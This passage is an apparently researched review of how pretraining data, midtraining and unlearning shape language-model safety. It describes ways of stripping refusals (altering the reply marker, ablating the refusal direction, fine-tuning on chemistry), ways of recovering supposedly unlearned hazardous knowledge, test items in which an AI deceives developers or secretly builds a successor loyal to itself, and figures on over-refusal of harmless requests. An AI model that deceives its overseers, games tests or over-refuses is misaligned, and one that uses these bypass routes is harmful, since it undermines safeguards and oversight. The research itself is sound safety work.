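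About 10% of documents received a reflection. These included every document that a classifier rated 3 or higher for harm on a scale from 0 to 5, which made up 5.5% of the corpus by tokens. An equal amount of harmless text also received reflections, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only next to harmful text. The reflections added 0.55% to the length of the corpus. The model learned to predict both the documents and the reflections.

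The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One version had reflections in its training data throughout pretraining, and another had them only during midtraining, which here means the final stage of pretraining. The comparison models trained on ordinary text or on text without the harmful documents. All the models then had the same post-training, which used example answers that expressed the constitution's values.

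Early reflections had the greatest effect on the models' apparent values. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model with early reflections chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the model with late reflections. For 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, these gaps were about 2 and 4 points. Filtering out the harmful documents gave no comparable benefit. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks.

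The growth with scale is encouraging, but it is based on only two model sizes, and training length changed along with size. The researchers measured values by comparing the probabilities the model gave to fixed answers, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. A model that prefers the honest option in a dilemma may not act honestly when it carries out a task.

In one test with the smaller models, the researchers left the harmful documents out of the loss but kept the reflections in it. The resulting model followed the constitution little better than an ordinary model. Versions with third-person comments or plain summaries did about as badly. Masking the harmful text preserved toxicity recognition in the Reddit experiment but removed most of the benefit here, which suggests that developers can't count on the gains adding up if they combine the two methods.

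The benefit also depends on post-training. Most of the advantage on the moral dilemmas disappeared when post-training used the original answers from the source datasets instead of answers matched to the constitution. Minder and colleagues say post-training has to attach the assistant to the character the model learned in pretraining, which they call "persona binding". To check that something carries over from pretraining, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited that article 21% as often as before, on average, while the ordinary model never did.

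The jailbreak resistance could be removed either by changing the marker in front of the assistant's replies or by deleting the direction associated with refusal from the model's activations. The models with reflections lost the most resistance, although those with early reflections kept their lead on values. One explanation the researchers offer is that a sharper representation of harm gives an attacker a clearer target. This is a problem for choosing data for steerability. If toxic text gives a model a cleaner toxicity direction, the developer can steer the model away from toxicity more easily, but so can a user with the weights who wants to make it more toxic.

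Further training on chemistry texts also weakened the refusals. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in one safety example from the earlier post-training for every 20 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model, and this takes much less compute than a new pretraining run.

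Minder and colleagues also tested the tagged model from Maini and colleagues. It resisted jailbreaks better than their own small models but refused 33.2% of harmless requests, while theirs refused 13.6–17.2%. When they applied their own post-training to its base model, it refused only 17.3% of harmless requests, but more attacks succeeded. So part of the tagged model's apparent safety came from refusing too much, although its developers had found no such problem on a different test.

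### A separate channel for control

All the methods so far put the label or comment in the same stream of tokens as the text, where other text can compete with it. They also make the developer decide before pretraining which traits to label. A developer who labels toxicity and later wants to control flattery has to start again. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems by giving the model a second input that carries only control signals.

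They explain the first problem with a formula. Let f stand for the kind of text, such as civil or abusive. A standard model has to infer f from the preceding text:

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

Suppose a slur has a 30% chance of coming next in abusive text and a 0.1% chance in civil text. If the model assigns a 90% probability to the thread being abusive, based on the preceding text, the slur's probability is about 27%. If f is set to "civil" instead, p(f | text) drops out and the slur's probability is 0.1%. Whoever writes the preceding text controls p(f | text), so the developer wants to set f somewhere the text can't change it.

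The researchers built the signals from a sparse autoencoder that had already split the activations of Google's Gemma 3 4B into 65,536 features. They dropped features that were very rare, very common or hard to interpret, which left 16,261, and then merged similar ones into groups. The final vocabulary has 844 units, each with a description in plain English. The researchers made it broad enough to describe most traits as a combination of units, so that the developer doesn't have to choose a few traits before training.

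During pretraining, the researchers divided each document into segments of roughly 256 tokens and worked out which units were active in each one. An encoder, a separate part of the network, received some of the active units and some of the inactive ones, each marked as present or absent. The main part of the network, which generates the text, could read the encoder's output but not change it.

The signals describe the segment that the model is about to predict, so they reveal part of its content. If C is the preceding text, Y the next segment and F the signals, the lowest loss the model can reach falls from H(Y | C) to H(Y | C, F), where H is the remaining uncertainty. The difference, I(Y; F | C), is the information about Y that only the signals provide, and it is the incentive for the model to use them. To increase this incentive, the researchers spliced documents together so that the preceding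 text was less useful for predicting the next segment.

At inference there is no next segment to describe, so the model predicts its own signals after each segment. A developer steers the model by mixing in the units for the behaviour they want. They can find these units from examples, or write a one-sentence description that a small trained component translates into units.

The main model, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters. The researchers tested it on AxBench, which measures how well a model can be made to express a given concept. They could steer it more strongly than a fine-tuned version of Pythia 2.8B, an older model of similar size, whether they steered Pythia with prompts, activation steering or a separate fine-tune for each concept. They could steer it about as strongly as they could by prompting two better models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B. Those models had trained on over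 20 times as many tokens, and their answers were better overall.

The larger difference was in robustness. The researchers tested how much of the steering effect remained when the prompt included adversarial text meant to counteract it.

| Model | How the concept was set | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Control channel, from examples | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B | Control channel, from a description | 88% |
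| Pythia 2.8B | Prompt, after training on steered conversations | 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B | List of units in the prompt, after the same training | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Prompt | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Prompt | 19% |

The Pythia rows show that post-training alone can provide much of this robustness. The first method steered Pythia more strongly than Mancelle-3B, and Pythia kept nearly as much of the effect. Pythia did worse against stronger attacks, though. An attacker trained for the purpose defeated 21 of 47 steered concepts in Pythia with the first method and 11 of 33 with the second, compared with 2 of 37 and 1 of 33 in Mancelle-3B. A smaller version of Mancelle, with 412 million parameters, outperformed a standard model of nearly the same size trained on the same data, so some of the improvement comes from the design itself.

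Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, lower than the fine-tuned Pythia's 38.6%. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating their 54 billion tokens of text almost ten times, which they did because computing the signals takes a lot of computing power. Labelling enough text for a single pass would take around half as much computing power as the pretraining run.

It is also unclear how well the channel would work for harmful traits. The researchers measured whether the model expressed general concepts from AxBench, not whether it could avoid them. Their corpus was educational web pages, and they discarded features that appeared in fewer than 0.001% of segments. If filtering made a trait rare enough, it could therefore end up without a unit, leaving the developer no direct way to turn it down. To control abuse this way, a developer would probably need to keep some abusive text in the corpus.

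The channel also doesn't protect a model whose weights are public, because a user who runs the model can set the units to whatever they like. Attacks that wrote directly into Mancelle-3B's internal activations weakened its steering about as much as they weakened ordinary steering.

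## Whether the effect of pretraining data survives post-training

Several experiments from 2026 show that some effects of pretraining data survive post-training, so developers may need to consider more than ability when choosing a corpus. These effects remain mostly where post-training has little bearing on the behaviour. Pretraining data can also affect how well a model keeps its refusals during later training, even when tests just after supervised fine-tuning show no difference.

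### Adding and removing text about AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on such text makes it behave like those systems when told it is an AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text (midtraining). They trained one model per corpus, and only the text about AI differed between the models. Each run cost about $35,000.

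The researchers left one corpus unfiltered. They filtered another with a blocklist, removing every document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", and every document that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating text that had passed the filter. The blocklist was deliberately broad. For example, it removed a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course, because a guest speculated about war with another intelligent species.

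For the other two corpora, the researchers kept the unfiltered text and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These were articles, textbook chapters and stories about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. In one corpus, the AI always did what its developers would want, while in the other it chose a misaligned action, such as deceiving them. The documents explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

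The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which they had based on textbook chapters about AI safety.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on more than 250,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer to questions that the documents covered. Random guessing would choose it 50% of the time.

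| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad conduct | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Unfiltered, plus good conduct | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

Post-training narrowed the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with examples of good conduct from about 36 points to 22. On the held-back questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned answer 29.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 9.6% for the model with examples of good conduct.

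The model trained on examples of bad conduct was the worst base model, but after post-training it did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training, as Li and colleagues argued for toxicity. This is some independent support for the 4chan result, but it comes from a single model whose misalignment rate fell sharply early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on text about misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues can't explain the drop.

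### Why good examples worked better than filtering

The filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one shrank from 14 points to 4 after post-training. Filtering also added little when combined with the examples of good conduct. The model trained with both chose the misaligned answer 15.6% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model trained with the examples alone.

Tice and colleagues' explanation is that a model with almost no text about AI doesn't know what an AI should do in a high-stakes situation. On a personality test, the filtered base model's answers were closer to chance than the other models' answers. The added documents fill this gap. Many describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so the model learns about the temptation and the reason to resist it together. Maini and colleagues' rewritten web pages worked in a similar way.

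The examples had to be fairly specific. Adding fiction with virtuous AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped much less. One possible reason is that stories spend many words on plot and scenery. Another is that the more successful documents closely resembled the test, and there were about 2,800 of them for each question they covered. The held-back questions only partly address this concern, because the same language model wrote them in the same format about similar risks.

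Part of the apparent benefit of filtering may come from weaker position bias rather than better values. The unfiltered model was the most likely to favour an answer because of its position. Since the researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders, this bias pulls a model's score towards 50%.

With the examples of good conduct, average accuracy on seven ability tests fell modestly, from 49% to 45%, or to 47% when the researchers added the examples only late in training. They trained only one model on each corpus, so they couldn't tell how much of the drop was due to chance.

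### Limits of the effect

The post-training in this experiment was a fairly mild test of whether the effect lasts. Its safety examples were mainly about toxicity and dangerous requests, so it was unlikely to change much about how a model chose between honesty and deception. Other training can also produce low misalignment rates without these documents. On the same test, the open models OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B chose the misaligned answer 17.3% and 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for the model with good examples.

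After training on another 728 million tokens of harmless data (Python code and multiple-choice questions), the models kept roughly the misalignment rates they had after post-training. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, all four became misaligned in unrelated conversations, and no pretraining corpus consistently protected against this.

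OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One version was trained on 340 million tokens about good conduct, another on as many about bad conduct, and a third on neither. All three were then trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but had no safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the versions ranked as expected but differed less than in the original experiment.

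The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. On all but two of the chat tests, the version with good examples and the version with bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version with neither. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt it to cheat, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on text about misalignment may matter more than whether the AI in the text behaves well. Geodesic Research, the group that ran the original experiment, now calls alignment pretraining "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through production post-training.

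### When post-training contradicts the documents

Examples of good behaviour in post-training often fit more than one motive, and documents the model was trained on earlier can influence which one it learns. Model spec midtraining is based on this idea. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on documents about its model spec, a written description of how it should behave.

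In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter of fairness rules or hire the cheapest crew. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about one of these motives, then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

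When the largest models were later tested on cases where the motives conflicted, the one trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So the documents largely determined what the models learned from ambiguous examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. These few examples had outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. In conversation, however, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

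The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter and 19% if it had not. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with descriptions. Most of these results come from a single run per condition, and the task is much simpler than the situations developers worry about.

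Documents can still have lasting effects in other settings. Baines and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) for evidence that training on documents about a constitution improved how Anthropic's models behaved as agents, and that this improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. According to *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), post-training on code may preserve values from midtraining better than post-training for helpfulness.

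### When to begin safety interventions

Sam and colleagues asked when to introduce the synthetic safety data of Maini and colleagues, with or without the harmfulness tags. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three models trained only on safe text until the safety data was introduced, after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout. The best starting point depended on the test and on whether the model used ordinary decoding or Safe Beam Search, which relies on the tags.

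| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | 20% | 0% |
| Attack with an optimised string | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Linear probes separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in the models that started at 0%, especially with tags. This may be why an early start helped Safe Beam Search. But under ordinary decoding, the model with the cleanest separation was not the safest. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general concepts before it sees safety data, but they did not test this.

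Models that started later also received less safety data in total. This can't fully explain the results, because models that started at 20% often did better than models that received more of it.

The safe-only model ranked last among the four base models, but none of the four was trained on the unfiltered corpus. The experiment therefore shows only that adding safety data to a filtered corpus helped. It doesn't test whether filtering alone is worse than no filtering. Maini and colleagues did include raw text, but their evidence on this point was weak.

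*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites both experiments as evidence that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour learned later. The timing experiment doesn't show this directly, because Sam and colleagues varied when safety data entered pretraining but did not compare how easily the two kinds of behaviour could be removed.

### The last text before post-training

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether the data used at the end of pretraining affects how well refusals survive later training. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of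 those answers.

All six copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, followed by DPO on general preference data. The researchers measured refusal erosion:

E = R(after supervised fine-tuning) − R(after the next stage)

R is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. A model whose R falls from 90% to 60% has an erosion of 30 points. Erosion separates how well a model keeps its refusals from how many it had to begin with.

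After supervised fine-tuning, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2%. DPO then reduced these rates by 32.2 and 24.0 points. A developer who tested the models only before DPO would have seen no reason to prefer the safety text.

To check whether the order mattered, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on both the safety text and a filtered web corpus, one in each order. The table shows the erosion on three sets of harmful requests.

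| Test | Web text only | Safety text only | Safety text, then filtered web text | Filtered web text, then safety text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 50.7 | 34.8 |

The safety text protected refusals only when it came last. The safety corpus had 219 million unique tokens, so the model read it about 2.3 times, but this repetition does not explain most of the benefit. With a single pass, erosion on XSTest was 35.3 points, almost the same as with repetition, and the AdvBench result was also close.

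The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning replaced DPO. Both models learned to find greatest common divisors equally well, but the web-text model lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text model lost 6.1. Repeating the DPO experiment with Pythia, another one-billion-parameter model, produced losses of 25.3 and 10.5 points, respectively.

The content of the safety text mattered, though the reason is unclear. Essays and guidelines about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusals but gave no consistent protection, so the model probably wasn't just learning stock phrases. Synthetic educational text, though unrelated to safety, gave partial protection. After DPO, the model trained on it did not differ significantly from the safety-text model in overall refusal rate.

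The safety-text OLMo model kept its refusals but also refused more harmless requests. A separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. In Pythia, however, the safety text preserved refusals without increasing refusals of harmless requests (37.7%, compared with 37.8% for web text).

The main obstacle to using this result in a large model is the amount of text required. After 49 billion tokens of training, adding safety text equal to about 1% of that total reduced erosion by 9.1 points on the full test sets. The same amount reduced erosion by 3.0 points (standard deviation 4.5) when added after 504 billion tokens, and by about 0.5 points after four trillion. If the benefit depends on the safety text's share of training, a developer would need about 240 billion tokens of it to reach 1% of a corpus the size of Beam's, roughly a thousand times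 as much as this safety corpus contained. But the model trained on four trillion tokens also kept most of its refusals without the safety text, so there was less erosion to prevent.

### Where corrective text should go

Tice and colleagues also varied when they added their synthetic documents. The versions that added them late in training used about 500 million tokens of these documents, less than a tenth of the amount in the versions that included them throughout. This table shows the share of misaligned answers without a system prompt.

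| When the documents appeared | Good conduct: base model | Good conduct: post-trained | Bad conduct: base model | Bad conduct: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Good examples added at the very end worked almost as well after post-training as examples included throughout, so a developer can try them on an existing base model before paying for a new pretraining run. Examples included only in midtraining did worse than either alternative. The first-person reflections from Minder and colleagues also had more effect on a model's apparent values when they appeared throughout pretraining.

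For most purposes, corrective text is best tried first at the end of pretraining, because testing it there takes little compute and Lu and colleagues' safety text worked only there. Tags for use with Safe Beam Search are an exception and should generally appear from the start. A developer who keeps examples of bad conduct should avoid putting them last without criticism, because models trained that way were worse than the unfiltered model even after post-training. The unsafe drafts in Lu and colleagues' safety text did not have this effect, perhaps because critiques and revisions accompanied them.

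The developer should also check the fine-tuning data for examples that contradict the corrective text, since 164 of them were enough to reverse a model's choices in the charter experiment. When comparing corpora, the developer should test the model after its last stage of training too, because the benefit of the safety text appeared only after DPO or reinforcement learning.

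## Removing a capability after training, and training so that it can be removed

A developer who leaves unwanted text in the corpus counts on dealing with its effects later. Suppression stops a capability from showing, while erasure takes it out of the weights. Suppression may be enough while the weights stay private, but once they are public, further training may bring the capability back quickly. Most attempts to remove a capability from a finished model have at best suppressed it. Methods that come closer to erasure either rebuild the weights or prepare for removal before pretraining starts.

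### What preference training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how DPO, the preference method that worked so well in the 4chan experiment, makes a model less toxic. They used GPT2-medium, a small and old model with 24 layers. Part of each layer is a block of 4,096 neurons, whose output is a weighted sum:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

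Each v is a fixed vector stored in the weights that makes certain tokens more probable, and each m depends on how strongly the current text activates that vector. The researchers trained a linear probe to detect toxic comments, then looked for the vectors closest to the probe's direction. Several of these promoted insults or obscenities. Subtracting one of these vectors from the activations in the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305.

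DPO did better, lowering toxicity to 0.208. But it barely changed the toxic vectors or any other part of the model (the cosine similarity between old and new weights was above 0.99 throughout). Many tiny changes across the layers shifted the activations so that they no longer triggered the toxic vectors. In terms of the formula, m fell and v stayed almost the same. The researchers could make the model toxic again by reactivating those vectors.

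If DPO worked the same way in the 4chan experiment, it only suppressed the toxicity of the model trained with 10% 4chan text. Activation steering can also only suppress toxicity, because it doesn't change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, likewise notes that inference-time methods preserve general ability but may leave the underlying representation intact.

### Unlearning and untraining

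Researchers call attempts to remove something from a trained model "unlearning". Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that the word covers two goals. Untraining aims for the model that would have resulted from training on the same corpus without the specific examples the developer wants removed. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, aims for the model that would have resulted if training had also left out every other text in the corpus that teaches the same behaviour or concept as those examples.

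Suppose 1,000 pages of a corpus explain how to pick locks, and a developer has found 50 of them. Perfect untraining would produce a model equivalent to one trained without those 50 pages, which could probably still explain how to pick locks because of the other 950. Perfect unlearning would produce a model equivalent to one trained without any of the 1,000 pages.

Untraining is the right goal when a person asks a company to delete their data. Unlearning is the right goal for removing toxicity or weapons knowledge, because no developer can list every text that contributed to them. Methods designed for one goal may fail at the other. For example, Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which untraining methods failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted data.

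### How RMU works

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, is one of the standard methods. The developer needs a forget set, which is text on the subject to remove, and a retain set of other text. Training then minimises this loss:

loss = average of |h(x) − r|² over the forget set + α · average of |h(x) − h₀(x)|² over the retain set

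Here h(x) is the model's activations at a chosen layer for input x, and h₀(x) is their value before unlearning. The vector r is fixed and has a random direction, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the activations for any text on the unwanted subject towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive little usable information. The second term keeps the activations for other text where they were.

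*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU can lower scores on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, without lowering MMLU scores much. But the loss doesn't require the model to lose the facts. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as disturbing activations only within a narrow window of layers. A model could satisfy the first term of the loss by disrupting how it retrieves the facts while still storing them.

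### How unlearned knowledge returns

One way to test unlearning is to retrain the model on the forbidden subject and see how quickly it recovers, but this retraining may teach the facts afresh. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by using facts where knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on the remaining 157. If the model had lost those 157 facts, retraining on the others should not have brought them back.

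Their strict standard for erasure requires that the weights after unlearning carry no information about the correct answer. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948, but the weights should look the same as if it had dated from 1949. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information between them.

Deeb and Roger tested three methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. They considered only versions that reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by at most 5%. None came close to removing the information. For knowledge from pretraining, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on the held-back facts, so most of the information was still in the weights. The questions were multiple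 choice, so guessing inflates this figure somewhat. If the original model scored 60% and guessing would score 25%, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or roughly four fifths of the knowledge above chance.

An attacker may be able to recover supposedly unlearned information without retraining the model. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) cites a study that did this by storing the weights at lower precision, which people routinely do to save memory.

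### Pretraining knowledge and added facts

Many unlearning benchmarks first fine-tune a model on invented facts, then test whether a method can remove them. This gives researchers control over what the model knows. But decisions about a pretraining corpus concern what a model learns in pretraining, which seems harder to remove.

The clearest evidence comes from models that handle both images and text. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same unlearning settings to real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, and to invented ones added by fine-tuning. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, knowledge of the invented people and places collapsed within the first pass over the forget set, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. Six of the eight earlier benchmarks the paper reviewed used only fine-tuned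 knowledge.

Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the difference. A developer can always remove a fact added in fine-tuning by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning, without damaging anything else. No such earlier model exists for pretraining knowledge. Under certain assumptions, they prove that removing pretraining knowledge must damage some other knowledge, and that the minimum damage grows faster than the amount of forgetting.

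Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, report a much larger gap with a 13-billion-parameter model. Removing 50 invented people lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by at most about 10%, while removing 20 celebrities lowered it by over 90%. The size of this gap is doubtful because they describe using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the invented people but not for the celebrities. Some of the damage may come from how they changed the weights. When they split the removal of the 50 invented people into five successive requests, the model had lost almost all its general ability by the end, so the methods can fail on fine-tuned knowledge too.

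RMU's results on the benchmark from Chew and colleagues show that a single kind of test can be misleading. In Qwen3-VL-8B, RMU cut accuracy on picture questions about the concepts it was meant to remove from 88.8% to 2.5% in one format. But accuracy on text-only questions about the same concepts fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%, so RMU had mostly broken the link between the pictures and the knowledge.

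### Distilling an unlearned model

A model that behaves like one that never learned a capability hasn't necessarily lost that capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

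They also used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to match another's outputs (the teacher's). The student started from random weights, and the teacher was the English-only model. The student learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did, so here distillation passed on the behaviour without the hidden knowledge.

In practice, a developer has no model trained on perfectly filtered data to copy. The researchers therefore suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with a standard unlearning method and used the result as the teacher. The students were far more resistant to relearning than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as resistant as a model that had never seen the forbidden data.

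Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. At α = 0 the student starts as a copy of the unlearned model, and at α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. Higher values of α made the student more resistant but increased the training needed to repair it. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computing power and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

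A student also inherits its teacher's faults. One version of the experiment tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. RMU produced a poor teacher, with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. A method that pushes the model towards random guesses on the forget set produced a better one, with 80% and 1.3%, and its student was more resistant to relearning.

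The results were also weaker on a more realistic task. When the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, distillation made relearning harder, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

If a company already plans to distil a small model from a larger one, applying unlearning to the larger model first adds little cost. Correcting a choice about the corpus this way is expensive for the company's largest model, at 60–80% of the cost of retraining.

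### Giving a capability its own parameters

A developer can instead decide before pretraining where in the network a capability should go, then delete that part after training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by controlling which weights each text can change. Training normally adjusts every weight using its gradient, which indicates how to change it. Gradient routing sets some of these gradients to zero, depending on what the text is about.

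Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they treated the articles as follows:

| Articles | Parameters in use | Parameters that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved ones only |
| Labelled as something else | All but the reserved ones | All but the reserved ones |
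| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the reserved parameters are set to zero. The rest of the network is prepared to work without them because it was trained on the second group of articles with those parameters switched off.

The model had 254 million parameters, and biology made up 3.7% of its training tokens. After the deletion, the researchers measured how much biology text they had to train it on before it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model. It needed 92 million tokens, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. When only the biology articles were left out of training, a model needed 85 million, and one that had gone through RMU needed 13 million. Some of the method's resistance to relearning may come from the model being slightly weaker overall, since the method took 5–6% more compute than ordinary training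 to reach the same general ability.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. In a second experiment, with English and Spanish children's stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. A filter would have let all of it into the corpus. With gradient routing, the remaining network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about one million tokens. Once the reserved parameters have specialised in Spanish, they absorb most of what the model learns from the unlabelled Spanish text. Less leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though that range is very small.

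*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. It added a module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch on any combination of modules, so one training run produces 16 different models. A vetted virologist could then use one that the public can't. With complete labels, removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and in both cases the gap between the resulting model and one trained on everything widened with scale.

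When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training data, their method did much better than filtering. They compared each model's loss on the removed subjects with that of an ordinary model during training, and recorded how far through training the ordinary model reached the same loss. A lower figure means better removal, and it was 60% for the modular model and 85% for the filtered ones. Much of a model's early progress on any subject is learning the language, so the modular model may have kept less knowledge of the removed subjects than 60% suggests.

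Ghosal and colleagues' method works at a much finer scale. They trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own combination of 100 neurons from a shared pool of 8,000 in each layer. Another 500 neurons were active for every article. Facts that appear in only one article tend to be stored in that article's neurons, because fewer other texts interfere with them there. Switching those neurons off removed the facts unique to the article but kept those that other articles repeat, so this is a method for untraining in Triantafillou and colleagues' sense.

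To remove a whole subject, the developer has to treat all the text about it as one source. Ghosal and colleagues did this with the seven Harry Potter books. With the books' neurons switched off, the model relearned their text no faster than a model that had never been trained on them. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books with a standard method recovered the text within ten training steps.

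All these methods require the developer to choose the subjects or sources before pretraining, as filtering does. Neither Roland nor Ghosal and their colleagues tested their methods after post-training, which might spread the knowledge back into the shared part of the network. The experiments removed subjects, sources and a language, but not a trait such as toxicity. Deleting the parameters that hold toxicity might also delete the model's ability to recognise it, which is a major reason to keep toxic text.

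### Removable concepts in image models

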